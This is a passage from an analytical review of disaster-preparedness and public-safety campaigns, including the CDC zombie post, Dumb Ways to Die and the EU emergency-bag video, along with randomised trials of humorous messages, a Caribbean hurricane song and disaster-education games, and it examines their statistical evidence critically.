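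The CDC's *Zombie Preparedness* page, last reviewed in October 2020, still called the campaign "a very effective platform" for engaging audiences. According to a blog at Dalhousie University, the CDC replaced the zombie blog post in 2021 with a campaign called Prepare Your Health, even though interest in the zombies had risen during the pandemic. The blogger suspects that zombies had become less funny by then, which seems plausible. If so, the CDC withdrew the post because of its tone, not because of any evidence about emergency kits.

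### Dumb Ways to Die

Metro Trains, which runs Melbourne's suburban railway, had a more specific aim than the CDC, and it also had some data on accidents. In November 2012, Metro and the advertising agency McCann released *Dumb Ways to Die*, a three-minute cartoon in which colourful blobs die foolishly to a catchy song. Its message is that getting hit by a train is the dumbest way to die.

According to Ward's *Has Dumb Ways to Die been effective?*, McCann's award submission listed four objectives: to increase awareness, generate publicity, collect 10,000 local pledges to be safe around trains, and reduce near misses and accidents at level crossings and platforms by 10% over 12 months. McCann had no earlier awareness figures for comparison and set no target for publicity.

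By the time Ward wrote, the video nevertheless had more than 97 million views, and the first spin-off game had 97 million downloads. But only 46% of the 18–29-year-olds the campaign was meant for reported having seen it, compared with 43% of all Australians aged 16 to 64. A global view count is therefore a poor measure of how many people a campaign reached in one age group in one city. Both percentages are still good for a public safety message, and well above the share of British adults who remembered any advice on preparing for emergencies.

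The campaign also easily passed its target for pledges. The Spikes Asia award entry *Dumb Ways to Die* lists 44,000 pledges from Melburnians in four months. McCann later counted about 90 million worldwide, made by pressing buttons and taking photos. Such a pledge is a very weak sign of intention. A commenter on Ward's article wrote that their 15-year-old stepson had played the game without realising it had anything to do with trains.

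### The 31% fall in near misses

The claim that the cartoon changed behaviour rests mainly on one comparison. From November 2011 to January 2012, Metro recorded 13.29 near misses at level crossings per million kilometres travelled. In the same months a year later, just after the launch, it recorded 9.17, which is 31% lower. The campaign's entry for a creative effectiveness award at Cannes, published on Love the Work, claims a 31% decrease in "near misses and accidents around trains", which sounds broader than near misses at level crossings.

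McCann compared the same months in both years, so it did not mistake the usual effects of summer and the school holidays for an effect of the campaign. Metro's separate claim of 20% fewer near misses at stations could partly reflect such seasonal effects, because it compared the two months after the launch with an annual average. But McCann's comparison covered only three months, when the video was at its most popular, while its own objective covered a year. McCann also described the level-crossing figure as "the biggest improvement" among its measures, and the best of several results is more likely than the others to be partly due to luck.

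The submission gives rates without the number of incidents, so readers can't tell directly how much of the fall was due to chance. OHS Career's *Upkeep required for train safety rhetoric* provides figures for a rough estimate. It reports 166 near misses on Melbourne's tracks in the first half of 2013, a rise of 14%, which implies about 146 in the earlier period, or roughly 75 every three months. If the 31% fall was from 75 near misses to 52, near misses happen independently, and the number of train-kilometres stayed the same, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2% to one of about 52%. The fall was therefore probably not due to chance alone, but the evidence for this is marginal, and the fall could have been very small.

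Even this interval is too narrow, because near misses vary more than the calculation assumes. In 2025, North East Media reported that pedestrian near hits on V/Line, Victoria's regional railway, had risen by more than 55% in a year. Metro may also have launched the campaign after an unusually bad period, in which case the numbers would probably have improved anyway. In another award entry, the agency wrote that accidents and deaths among young people had been rising for years (McCann Melbourne, 2013).

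Changes in reporting make the figures even harder to interpret. Leah Waymark, Metro's head of corporate relations, told Ward that the company had introduced new hotlines and incentives for staff to report near misses, and concluded, "You can't use that data really." More reporting can't explain the 31% fall, and if it had already begun by the launch, the true improvement was larger. But it could explain much of the later rise.

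That rise was large. Transport Safety Victoria, the state regulator, counted 182 pedestrian near misses at level crossings in 2013, up 66% on the year before and more than in any of the previous four years. SafetyRisk's *Why Are Even More Dumb People Dying?* (2014), a post on a blog critical of the campaign, reproduces the regulator's press release. The count covers the whole state and excludes vehicles, so it isn't directly comparable with McCann's. The cartoon may still have worked if the hotlines caused most of the increase. Otherwise, any benefit was short-lived or too small to offset whatever else was happening. Either way, the near-miss data can't support the claim of a lasting 31% reduction.

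McCann argued that the campaign deserved much of the credit because Metro had barely changed its other safety procedures. Waymark disagreed, telling Ward that the cartoon was "only one component" of what Metro was doing. Metro had no obvious reason to play down its own famous campaign, so Waymark's statement is fairly strong evidence against giving the cartoon sole credit.

### Injuries and deaths

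Defenders have a better argument in serious passenger injuries, which fell from 31 in 2012 to 13 in 2013, with 5 in the first half of 2014. A railway is unlikely to overlook a serious injury, so the hotlines probably had little effect on these figures. Chance alone is also an unlikely explanation, because a split as uneven as 31 and 13 would happen only about once in a hundred times if the risk had been the same in both years.

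Ward also gives the regulator's figures, whose timing is less favourable to the cartoon. They cover staff, trespassers and other members of the public as well as passengers. They show 12 serious injuries in the first quarter of 2012, 7 in the second and 14 in the fourth, when the video came out and drew its first huge audience. The total for 2013 was 26. Injuries therefore fell after the launch, but not in the quarter of the launch, when McCann's near-miss figures were improving. Passengers can also hurt themselves in falls that don't involve ignoring a barrier. The cartoon may have prevented some injuries, but any of Metro's other measures may have done so too.

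Deaths are too rare to show whether the campaign worked. The national regulator's *Annual Safety Report 2014* (2014) lists 93 deaths in 2013–14 on the railways it covered, in several states and territories, and all but nine were suspected suicides or trespassers. An opinion piece, Mumbrella's *Stop using vanity metrics to measure behaviour change*, argued that Metro should have put its effort into preventing suicide, and that the cartoon might trivialise it. That worry is reasonable, since the song calls death by train dumb, but nobody appears to have measured the risk in the campaign's own data.

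The appendix *Dumb Ways to Die* in the book *Does It Work?* checks the campaign's claims, mostly against the state regulator's data, and reasonably concludes that nobody can say with any certainty whether the campaign was effective. McCann hopes for a long-term benefit as children who grew up with the game start travelling alone, but this will be difficult to detect. The Victorian Government's *Victorian Railway Crossing Safety Strategy 2018–2027* (2018) describes a programme, begun in 2015, to remove 50 level crossings by the end of 2022. Removing those crossings would have ended near misses there regardless of what the children remembered.

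### The European Commission's emergency bag

On 26 March 2025 the European Commission urged the EU's 450 million citizens to store enough food, water and other essentials to last at least 72 hours (Associated Press, 2025). Hadja Lahbib, the commissioner for crisis management, promoted the advice with a video modelled on those in which celebrities show what is in their handbags. She unpacked water, canned food, medicine, a torch, a penknife, cash, documents in a waterproof folder and a pack of cards to what the Taipei Times (2025) called "off-key jazz piano", and joked about needing glasses to see what was going on.

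News reports generally described the video as tongue-in-cheek and repeated the list. The lifestyle magazine nss G-Club was more critical, calling the video an extreme case of politics clashing with the formats of social media. The coverage brought the advice to people who might never have watched the video. But the reports came out at the launch, before anyone could measure an effect on what households stored.

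The Commission planned guidelines for getting the population to at least 72 hours of self-sufficiency, according to BreakingNews.ie, and surveys could measure progress toward that goal. As the British survey showed, it would be better to ask people how many litres of water they have than to give them a box to tick. Even a clear rise would be hard to credit to Lahbib's jokes, though, because the video came out on the same day as the strategy it advertised, in all member states at once, while war and cyberattacks were in the news. People who bought water that week may have done so because the announcement frightened them.

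### When an agency can joke during a crisis

The CDC, Metro and the Commission all joked about emergencies that hadn't happened yet. In *#TheSmoreYouKnow and #emergencycute*, McBride and Ball (2022), who both work for the US Geological Survey (USGS), consider when scientific agencies can joke during a real emergency. They want the humor to help people cope and to build trust in the agency, not to get people to store supplies.

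Their main advice is that agencies should wait until people are no longer in immediate danger before joking, because an early joke can seem cruel, though one that comes too late can seem out of touch. It also helps if the joke comes from someone the community already knows and trusts. The safest subjects are the agency itself and animals. Agencies should never mock the people affected, and some events, such as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, are too terrible for any joke. Ball told PreventionWeb, for *Roosters, s'mores, and #EmergencyCute*, that it may be best not to joke if there is any doubt.

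McBride and Ball draw on two events they worked on as responders. During the 2018 eruption of Kīlauea in Hawaii, which destroyed more than 700 homes and other structures, residents streamed live video of the lava. About two weeks in, they began joking about a rooster that kept crowing near one of the cameras, and named it Rusty the Lava Rooster. The USGS joined in only after residents tagged it. This seems a sensible way to judge the timing, because the people losing their homes were already joking.

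On 28 May, nearly a month into the eruption, someone asked on Twitter whether it was safe to roast marshmallows over the lava. The USGS team worried that silence might encourage thrill-seekers to enter closed areas, so it replied that this wasn't safe and that the gases would make the marshmallows taste bad. At least 197 articles followed. Some people enjoyed the joke, but others thought it disrespectful to the residents. An agency therefore can't rely on a fixed waiting period before joking, especially when a joke spreads well beyond the community it was meant for.

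The other case suggests that two weeks can also be longer than necessary. New Zealand's earthquake monitoring project, GeoNet, began posting pictures of baby animals under the hashtag #emergencycute two days after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of November 2016. The response was largely positive, perhaps because the pictures weren't jokes about the earthquake. GeoNet later posted them only after strong aftershocks.

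McBride and Ball also describe a disastrous attempt at lightness in Italy. Before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, an official told people not to worry about a series of tremors and to have a glass of wine instead. The earthquake killed more than 300 people, and a court convicted scientists who had advised on the risk, though they were later acquitted. The false reassurance was much worse than the joke, but the joke reinforced it. An agency has good reason to stay serious while it is unsure whether the danger has passed.

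This guidance is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. McBride and Ball describe their model as unvalidated, and they judge success mainly by likes, shares and replies to posts from teams they had worked with. They don't report how many people trespassed before and after the marshmallow tweet, although one of its purposes was to keep people away from the lava. A count of likes would also miss anyone who stopped following the agency because a joke upset them.

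### What would have shown an effect

Records without a comparison group can show what an agency did, what it cost and how many views it got. They can sometimes also show what caused a change, if the change is sudden and far larger than normal variation. Traffic to the CDC's blog rose from under 80 views an hour to more than 30,000, an increase large enough to attribute to the zombie post without a control group. A 31% fall in near misses is much harder to interpret, because similar counts can rise by more than 50% from one year to the next.

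A follow-up survey by the CDC would have had the same difficulty. Khan's post appeared two weeks before the start of the hurricane season, when many Americans check their supplies anyway. If more people had owned a kit in July than in April, the zombie post and the start of the season would have explained the increase equally well.

Staggering a campaign by region solves much of this problem. The CDC couldn't have kept a viral post from half the country, but it could have sent its zombie posters and lesson plans to a random half of interested school districts in the first year and to the rest in the second. Comparing the two groups at the end of the first year would have shown how much the materials increased families' supplies. The Commission could have asked willing member states to promote the emergency bag in a random order. With only 27 countries, the result would be imprecise, so randomizing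 regions within countries would work better.

Metro could have compared matched areas by putting posters at 40 level crossings and none at 40 others with similar traffic, and using cameras to count people who walked around lowered barriers. The change at the crossings without posters would have shown roughly how much of any fall would have happened anyway. Unlike the hotlines, cameras don't depend on whether a driver decides to file a report. The test would have measured only what the posters added to the video's effect, since people at all 80 crossings could have watched it online.

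To judge the video's effect, Metro would have needed monthly counts from well before and well after November 2012, collected under the same reporting rules. Analysts could then have estimated the existing trend and seasonal pattern, and looked for a lasting drop that began at the launch. Ideally they would also have had figures from a similar city where few people had seen the video, though its worldwide popularity would have made one hard to find.

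Testing the campaign's own objective would have required a very long series. Detecting a 10% fall with 80% probability takes about 1,500 near misses in each period, even if the counts vary only by chance. At roughly 300 near misses a year, that means five years of data before the launch and five after it. By then the state was removing the level crossings, so analysts would have had to follow only those that remained. These would have had fewer near misses, so the analysis would have needed even more years of data.

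## Randomised tests of playful hazard messages

The CDC's zombie post was public, so the agency couldn't withhold it from some people to measure its effect. Researchers instead showed it to half of a group of students and gave the other half a serious version. Others have run similar experiments with a song about hurricanes and with a city government's jokes. These experiments don't measure whether people would have opened the message unprompted, which the zombie campaign depended on.

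### Zombies against natural disasters

Fraustino and Ma (2015), in *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign*, interviewed one of the campaign's managers, reviewed the CDC's figures and ran an experiment. According to a press release on Newswise (2015), 232 college students took part online.

Fraustino and Ma used a two-by-two design, varying both the medium and the tone of the message. They randomly assigned each student a humorous or serious version, delivered either through social media, such as a blog, or in a traditional form, such as a newsletter. This design lets researchers test the effects of both features with one sample. For example, they can compare everyone who read about zombies with everyone who didn't, whatever the medium.

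Fraustino and Ma based the humorous version on the CDC's post. For the serious version, they kept the text but replaced the zombies with natural disasters, according to their article for the National Communication Association. The swap is easy because Khan opens the post by saying that there are all kinds of emergencies to prepare for and gives a zombie apocalypse as an example.

Students who read about zombies had significantly weaker intentions to get a kit, make a plan, be prepared and look for more information. The medium made no difference. These results shouldn't count as four separate confirmations, since a student who wants to be prepared will usually want a kit and a plan too.

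The article gives the direction of the effects but not their size, which can be roughly estimated from the number of students. If about 116 students read each kind of text, a difference needs a d of about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so the observed differences were probably at least that large. At 0.26, the average student who read about zombies has a weaker intention than about 60% of those who read about natural disasters. The true effect could easily be smaller. An experiment with 232 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a d of about 0.37, and an effect well below that will usually reach significance only if chance exaggerates it.

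Fraustino and Ma attribute the result to trivialisation. They may be right, but replacing zombies with natural disasters changes the hazard as well as the tone. A student might decide to store water after reading about hurricanes because hurricanes are real. Testing a funny post about hurricanes would help separate the two explanations, and such a post is closer to what most agencies would want to publish.

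*The persuasive efficacy of real versus salient hazard scenarios* (2018) has the same limitation. The researchers compared the zombie message with a similar one about a hurricane, tornado or earthquake. People who read about the real hazard had more positive attitudes to preparing, stronger intentions and a greater sense of risk. They also knew more about preparing, which is surprising because humour's average advantage in Walter and colleagues' review was largest for knowledge. The researchers attribute their results to people thinking more carefully about a threat that could affect where they live. If so, the zombie message may have done worse because it wasn't about a particular place, and a joke about local floods might avoid this problem.

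Kruvand and Bryant asked whether the zombie campaign could inform young people and lead them to act. According to Keener (2017), a planning student writing for the blog Carolina Angles, they gave an online preparedness survey to two groups of undergraduates, one that had seen the zombie post and one that had seen the CDC's traditional materials, and found no significant difference between them. Pickering and colleagues add that the survey measured students' intention to put together a kit, and they list the study among those that evaluated preparedness before and after a programme. Keener doesn't say whether the students were randomly assigned. If they weren't, the two groups may have differed from the start.

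These results are compatible with Fraustino and Ma's, because a small disadvantage can fail to reach statistical significance. The zombie message did not do better than ordinary advice in any of the comparisons. It did worse in two and about the same in Kruvand and Bryant's.

### What the students couldn't do

Fraustino and Ma's students couldn't scroll past the message, so the zombies' ability to attract attention couldn't affect the results. The lack of difference between media is also less informative, because social media help a message mainly by letting people pass it on, and these students had already received it.

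Fraustino and Ma say that the campaign deserved its success in raising awareness, and that it brought preparedness to people whom agencies find hard to reach. But they also suggest that the zombie post may have reduced some young adults' already low intentions to prepare. Their experiment doesn't support that suggestion, because all four versions of the message contained advice on preparing, and there was no comparison group that read nothing or read about something else.

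### A song for hurricane season

The researchers who tested *Disaster Fighters*, a song and music video about preparing for hurricanes, did include such a group. The project grew out of a World Bank study of why people in the Caribbean don't prepare. According to PreventionWeb's *Caribbean*, the study found that people don't receive the messages, don't feel personally at risk, don't trust what the government tells them, or simply don't act. In 2020, musicians in Haiti recorded a song with advice on preparing, and local radio stations played it across the country. *Preparing for hurricane season*, by Varotto, Carrasco and colleagues, reports that the Caribbean Disaster Emergency Management Agency launched the regional version in 2021 with the communications firm Pacifico.

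*Disaster Fighters* features well-known Caribbean musicians and cricketers, including DJ Bravo and Daren Sammy. It presents hurricane season as something a team can train for, with instructions to make a plan, gather supplies, protect homes and help neighbours. According to PreventionWeb's *Caribbean artists, sports stars, TikTok influencers join forces for hurricane season*, the organisers also planned a TikTok challenge in which people would film themselves singing the line "Make A Plan". Even someone who hears only that line gets useful advice that is free to follow.

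Estimates of the song's reach vary. In *Can a Song Help People Prepare for a Hurricane?*, Rodríguez Nuesch, who helped create the video, writes that it reached about five million people. He also calls this figure "five million views", which would mean fewer people if some watched it more than once. PreventionWeb estimates that the whole campaign reached 20 million people in 19 countries, which may include people who heard the song on the radio or read about it in one of the 380 media articles.

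Rodríguez Nuesch tested the song for a master's degree at the London School of Economics, and later published the study with Ganga Shreedhar and Felipe Dominguez-Cornejo in the *International Journal of Disaster Risk Reduction*. He reports that 974 people from 11 Caribbean countries took part online, while PreventionWeb's project page gives 977 people and 12 countries. The researchers may have dropped three people from the analysis who were the only participants from a twelfth country. His figure is probably better, because he gives it when describing the published study.

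Each participant saw an unrelated message, conventional written advice or the music video. The researchers then measured participants' intention to prepare and any steps they took to prepare during the study. They also asked about risk perception, trust in the message and self-efficacy.

| Outcome | Written advice | Music video |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to prepare | Increased | Similar increase, just short of significance |
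| Immediate action | No detectable increase | No detectable increase |
| Self-efficacy | Lower than with the video | Increased |
| Emotions | Hope and safety, but more worry, fear and anxiety | Hope, happiness, pride, safety and joy |

Intentions increased by similar amounts with the text and the song, but only the text's increase passed the threshold for statistical significance. This doesn't establish that the text affects intentions and the song doesn't. To show that the text was better, the researchers would have needed a significant difference between the two.

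The song's clearest advantage was in self-efficacy, where it beat both the written advice and the unrelated message. That agrees with Doré and colleagues' review of entertainment-education, in which dramas and similar formats raised self-efficacy more than they raised intentions. But people who watched the video didn't have stronger intentions than people who read the text. In Witte's model, people act when they see a serious threat and feel able to deal with it, so the text may have offset the song's advantage in self-efficacy by making people more worried about the threat.

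If so, an agency should use both. In a separate article, Rodriguez Nuesch recommends combining them, with music to get attention and direct text to tell people what to do. He also suggests playing the music before the season starts and switching to short official instructions when a storm approaches. This advice is sensible, but the trial didn't test it, because nobody received both the song and the text.

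People who watched the video also reported greater trust in the message. Trust in an unrelated message is an odd baseline for trust in hurricane advice, so the written advice is the more useful comparison, but Rodríguez Nuesch reports a significant advantage over the text only for self-efficacy. The trial can't show how much of any benefit came from the music, because the video also had famous cricketers and a sporting metaphor. The same cricketers reading out the advice might have done equally well.

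Neither message detectably increased the actions people took during the study. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. With about 325 people in each group, an effect that just misses significance has a d of about 0.15. If intentions changed by that much and behaviour by a little over half as much, as in Webb and Sheeran's experiments, the effect on behaviour would have a d of about 0.08, and the trial would have had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 2,400 people in each group. The trial also doesn't show what people did later, when they had time to go shopping.

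Rodríguez Nuesch, who made the song, also helped to evaluate it, so he had a reason to look for good news. The project page mentions the gains in trust and self-efficacy but not the lack of any detectable change in action. He does report that lack of change in his own article, where he writes that turning instructions into a song "did not automatically change behaviour". He would probably have left that out if he had wanted only to promote the song. An independent team should still repeat the trial, ideally checking people's supplies a month later.

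### Jokes from a city government

A joke can also affect how people see the agency that makes it. Hämpke, Röseler and Thielsch (2022), in *Is Being Funny a Useful Policy?*, tested this with minor crises that were already under way. They asked 517 German-speaking adults to imagine living in a city and to read about three problems there: a shortage of road salt after heavy snow, a faulty speed camera and broken ticket machines. After each problem, participants saw a tweet in which the city government apologised or responded in a similar way. Half saw humorous tweets and half saw plain ones. The researchers also varied whether the government was to blame.

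On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read the humorous tweets trusted the government slightly less (4.53 against 4.75). They also liked the tweets less (4.07 against 4.42) and reported less positive feeling. The loss of trust was small (d of about 0.22), but being to blame for the broken ticket machine reduced trust in the government only a little more, from 4.78 to 4.51.

The jokes had no significant overall effect on what people intended to do, such as following the city's advice or visiting its website. On one of the six questions, people who saw the jokes were less willing to ask family and friends to follow the advice (4.59 against 4.83). With six questions, there's a fair chance that one will show a difference by luck, so this is weak evidence of harm.

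The jokes may not have been funny enough. Hämpke and colleagues chose them by showing 32 tweets to 13 people, 12 of them women, and using the three that seemed funniest. Participants in the main experiment rated these 4.25 out of 7 for humour, compared with 2.23 for the plain tweets. A professional comedian might have written funnier ones, but most city governments don't employ comedians, so jokes of this quality are a fair test of what they would publish.

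The effect of the jokes on trust also differed between the three problems, which is a reason to generalise cautiously. Just over a third of the participants worked in fire safety, rescue services or disaster control, and may see jokes about a crisis differently from other people. Hämpke and colleagues advise against humour in crisis communication on social media, even when the crisis is minor. That seems right for a city apologising for its own failures, because someone stuck at a broken ticket machine can easily take a joke to mean that the city doesn't care. A cartoon about torches in a quiet month carries much less of that risk, because nobody is waiting for the agency to fix anything.

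### When a weaker message with wider reach wins

An agency choosing between a funny message and a serious one needs to know how many more people will act because of each:

additional people who act = people reached × change in each person's probability of acting

The change has to be measured against seeing no message. Suppose that 20% of households would store water this month anyway. A serious post that reaches 10,000 households and raises the share by 4 percentage points, to 24%, leads 400 more to store water. A zombie post that reaches 100,000 and raises the share by only 1 point, to 21%, leads 1,000 more to do so. The table shows how the number of additional households depends on the size of the effect. All the figures are invented.

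| Hypothetical message | Households reached | Change in probability | Additional households that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious post | 10,000 | +4 points | +400 |
| Zombie post, weak effect | 100,000 | +1 point | +1,000 |
| Zombie post, very weak effect | 100,000 | +0.2 points | +200 |
| Zombie post, no effect | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Zombie post, harmful effect | 100,000 | −0.5 points | −500 |

A message with a weaker effect per reader has the larger total effect if its reach is large enough to make up the difference. With ten times the reach, the zombie post needs more than a tenth of the serious post's effect per reader, or more than 0.4 points. The real zombie post's reach was so much greater than that of Khan's other posts that almost any positive effect would have been enough.

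Fraustino and Ma's experiment measured only the difference between the zombie and serious versions, so it can't show whether the zombie post worked better than no message. Suppose a similar experiment found that readers of the zombie post were 3 percentage points less likely to store water than readers of the serious post. If the serious post raises the share who store water by 4 points compared with no message, the zombie post raises it by 1, and 1,000 more of every 100,000 readers store water. If the serious post raises it by only 2 points, the zombie post lowers it by 1, and 1,000 fewer do. The experiment would find the same difference in both cases, but the agency should publish the zombie post only in the first.

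This decision therefore requires a comparison group that gets no message or an unrelated one. In the Caribbean trial, which had such a group, the song probably raised intentions a little and certainly didn't lower them by much. This is better evidence for a popular campaign than anything from the zombie experiments. Among five million people, an increase of just one in a thousand would mean 5,000 more people taking action.

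A change that small is hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 21%, researchers would need more than 25,000 households in each group. A smaller trial might estimate the zombie post's effect at +1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to +3. Across 100,000 households, that interval ranges from 1,000 fewer prepared households to 3,000 more. Wider reach increases the uncertainty along with the benefit, so an agency has more reason to test a message for harm if it expects the message to go viral.

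The people a joke brings in may also respond differently from an agency's usual readers. In the hypothetical example, perhaps only the 10,000 regular readers respond to the zombie post with the 1-point increase, while the other 90,000 enjoy it but do nothing to prepare. The post then adds only 100 households, fewer than the serious one. Newcomers could instead respond more than regular readers of a preparedness blog, who may already have stored water and have less left to do. Neither the CDC's page views nor an experiment on students who had no choice about reading can show which group responds more.

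### How wide reach can do harm

The calculation so far uses a fixed effect for each message, but popularity can change that effect. As a message spreads, people add their own jokes, which may mock it. Jang, Norman and colleagues studied this in *An experimental test of the effects of public mockery*, after social media users made fun of "Say No to Raw Dough", a CDC campaign about food poisoning from uncooked flour. Some of their 681 participants saw users mocking the campaign, and others saw serious responses.

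The mockery could weaken intentions to avoid the risk by changing injunctive norms, which are beliefs about what other people approve of. Someone who sees a crowd laughing at the advice may conclude that nobody expects them to follow it. Top comments that make fun of people with cupboards full of tins could have the same effect on readers of a post about storing water.

Suppose the first 20,000 people see such a post with friendly comments and become 1 percentage point more likely to store water, which adds 200 people who do so. The post then spreads to another 80,000 people, who see it mainly through accounts that mock it and become half a percentage point less likely to store water, which subtracts 400. Overall, 200 fewer people store water than if the agency had published nothing. An agency that counted only views would miss this loss and judge the second stage more successful than the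 first. These numbers are also invented, and a joke that comes from the agency may attract less mockery than an earnest warning about biscuit dough.

The total loss of trust would likewise depend on how many people saw the message. If the city in Hämpke and colleagues' experiment told its joke to a few hundred followers, the damage would be negligible, but if the joke went viral because people found it tactless, many more residents would trust the city slightly less the next time it asked them to do something.

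### Testing attention and action together

Researchers can measure both halves of the calculation by testing messages that people are free to ignore. For example, a council could email 20,000 randomly chosen residents about collecting a free water container from the library. Half would get a zombie-themed subject line and advice, the other half would get a subject line and advice about storms, and the library would record who came.

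The council should count the containers collected by everyone it emailed, including people who never opened the message. Suppose 1,000 people open the storm email and 8% of them collect a container, while 3,000 open the zombie email and 4% of them do. The zombie email leads to 120 containers being collected and the storm email to 80, even though the storm email has twice the collection rate among people who read it. Fraustino and Ma made that kind of comparison, among readers only. A third group of 10,000 who received no email would show how many people would have come anyway.

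This test would measure the attention a funny subject line attracts, but not much of the sharing. Residents who liked the zombie email might forward it to neighbours in the other groups, which would make the differences between groups look smaller than they should. To measure sharing as well, the council would have to work with other councils and assign each town a single email, since most people forward local news to others who live nearby.

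## Trials of disaster games

In the trials so far, people read, heard or watched messages. In a serious game, they have to decide what to do and then see the consequences. That might raise self-efficacy, which jokes don't seem to do. But players can store water in a game much more easily than at home, so a high score is no evidence that they have actually stored any.

### How a disaster game teaches

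*Exploring spiral narratives with immediate feedback in immersive virtual reality serious games* (Feng, González and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual reality game from New Zealand that trains adults to respond to an earthquake in an office building. When the building starts to shake, the player has to find cover. If the player picks a table close to the windows, a red cross appears and the player has to try again in the same scene. Once the player picks a safer table, the game shows a green tick, plays a "ding" and gives a short written explanation before the story moves on.

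Next, the player decides whether to collect a wallet, phone and laptop before leaving, and which way to go. Taking the lift is a mistake. An aftershock comes during the evacuation. The player can turn off the power to a sparking electrical appliance and offer to help someone stuck under a table.

Players must choose before they see the answer, so those who believe in running outside during an earthquake find out that this is wrong. Someone reading the same advice in a leaflet could skim past it without noticing that it contradicts what they believe. The feedback comes while players still remember why they made the choice. A mistake in the game is harmless, though in a real earthquake it could put them under falling glass. Players also repeat the scene, so everyone finishes it by doing the right thing. Feng and colleagues mark wrong choices with only a silent cross because people can end up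 remembering a mistake that gets too much attention.

Vázquez-Vílchez, Carmona-Molero and Ouariachi-Peralta analysed six free digital games in *How to communicate and educate more effectively on natural risk issues*. In Build a Kit, a US government game whose main character is a girl in a wheelchair, the player picks out items useful in an emergency from a bedroom, a living room and a bathroom. In Stop Disasters!, a United Nations game, the player decides which buildings to put up or strengthen, where to place hospitals and which barriers to build. Short texts explain what each material is for, and the player earns points for putting a building in a suitable place.

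These games give practice at very different things. An office worker could have to take cover exactly as players do in the virtual office. Choosing a torch on a screen is practice at recognising what belongs in an emergency kit, but not at buying it. Players of Stop Disasters! mostly make decisions that a mayor would make, so householders may come to understand flood defences better without learning anything new to do at home.

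### How researchers have tested the games

*Gamified Disaster Education* (Heidenreich, Kox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 132 publications from 2007 to 2025 on games about natural hazards. Flooding was the most common subject, followed by earthquakes. Only 42 of the publications measured any effect on players. The rest described a game or tested whether people could use it.

Of those 42, only 8 compared players with a control group and only 5 included a follow-up questionnaire some time later. None of the 132 was preregistered, so no team had published its plan before collecting the data. Preregistration makes it harder to drop a disappointing result. Heidenreich and colleagues found few negative or null results, so they assume that some have gone unpublished.

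In 34 of the 42 trials, researchers questioned players before and after the game. This can easily make a game look better than it is, because many people do better the second time they take the same test, having learned from the first attempt what to look out for. Heidenreich and colleagues note that no team split its players into groups to check for this, and they describe some of the methods as borderline "pseudo-evaluations".

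A board game for Caribbean schoolchildren shows how hard such results are to interpret. In *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, Bradley, McFarland and Clarke (2014) report that 75 pupils on two groups of islands played the game and discussed the hazards over two days. In the Turks and Caicos Islands, average scores rose from 51% to 92% on landslides, but only from 69% to 75% on floods. The pupils probably learned something about landslides, but the researchers measured knowledge by scores in the game itself, so some of the improvement may be because the pupils got better at playing it. The discussions may also have taught them as much as the game did.

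The results of the 42 studies are nevertheless fairly consistent on knowledge. Twelve, including two of Stop Disasters!, found that players knew more facts after the game than before, and three more found a gain compared with a control group. Exceptions include a game about heat in Taiwan that taught something only to people who didn't regularly play computer games. Heidenreich and colleagues conclude that they can't recommend either games or other methods of disaster education over the other, which seems right, since few of the studies compared them.

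### What players learn

The most careful early experiments used games about earthquakes. Tanes ran two experiments for a Purdue University dissertation, *Earthquake risk communication with video games*, and randomly assigned participants to five conditions. Some didn't play, some played once, and the rest played repeatedly with no set goal, a goal set by the researcher, or a goal they set themselves.

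Bradley and colleagues describe a trial by Tanes in which 250 college students signed up for time slots and Tanes randomly assigned each slot to a condition. Students who played Beat the Quake scored higher on a multiple-choice test about responding to an earthquake than those who didn't play. It made no significant difference who set the goals. Because everyone in a slot got the same treatment, the trial is less precise than one that assigned 250 students individually, but it's much better evidence than comparing players' scores before and after the game.

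Playing repeatedly may help. In *Goal setting outcomes*, Tanes and Cho (2013) report that students who played repeatedly with their own goals learned more than those who played once without any. Since the type of goal didn't seem to matter, the extra play is the more likely explanation. However, repeated play improved results in only one of the dissertation's two experiments, and students who play more also spend more time on the subject, so they might have learned as much by rereading a leaflet.

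In a 2017 experiment that Heidenreich and colleagues describe, Tanes also found that people who played A Quake Story gained more self-efficacy, or confidence in their own abilities, than people who didn't play. Five other studies found that self-efficacy rose between the start and the end of a game, but they had no comparison group. Dramas and songs raised self-efficacy too. Succeeding at a task, even on a screen, plausibly makes people feel more capable.

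Much more evidence exists about health games than about disaster games. *Effectiveness of Digital Serious Games on Knowledge and Attitudes in Public Health* (Huang, 2026) reviewed 40 randomised trials with 8,764 participants, on subjects from vaccination to tooth decay. The effect on knowledge was d = 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.99), which means the average player knew more than about 75% of the comparison group. The effect on attitudes was d = 0.50 (0.27 to 0.76).

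These effects are large for this subject, and larger than the average effects of humour or drama on knowledge. But some of the trials may have compared players with people who got no teaching at all, since Huang's criteria allowed this. Trials of entertainment-education found much smaller effects when the comparison group got some other material, and the same may be true of games.

The results also varied widely between trials. Huang calculated that a new game's effect on knowledge could plausibly range from −0.97 to 2.29. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one new game in five would teach less than the alternative. For attitudes, the range was −0.42 to 1.43, so about one in eight would do worse than the alternative. A new game therefore has a good chance of success but, like a humorous message, needs testing before an agency pays to distribute it.

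In Huang's review, games that people played over several sessions had larger effects than games they played once (0.76 against 0.43 for knowledge, and 0.53 against 0.30 for attitudes). This comparison is between different trials, so the games with several sessions may also have been better designed or had keener players. Still, the result agrees with one of Tanes's experiments, and letting people replay a game adds little expense. The review doesn't cover behaviour, so it can't show whether the extra sessions changed what people did.

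### Games against leaflets, lessons and drills

Agencies usually have leaflets already, and schools have lessons and drills, so the useful question is whether a game adds enough to these to justify its cost.

Feng and colleagues divided 99 university students and staff into three groups to compare their virtual office with a leaflet. One group played the version in which players repeat a scene until they get it right, one played a version in which the story continues whatever the player chooses, and one read the leaflet. Knowledge and self-efficacy rose in both groups of players but, according to Heidenreich and colleagues, neither rose more than in the leaflet group. In an earlier experiment by the same team, players learned more facts than leaflet readers but again gained no more self-efficacy.

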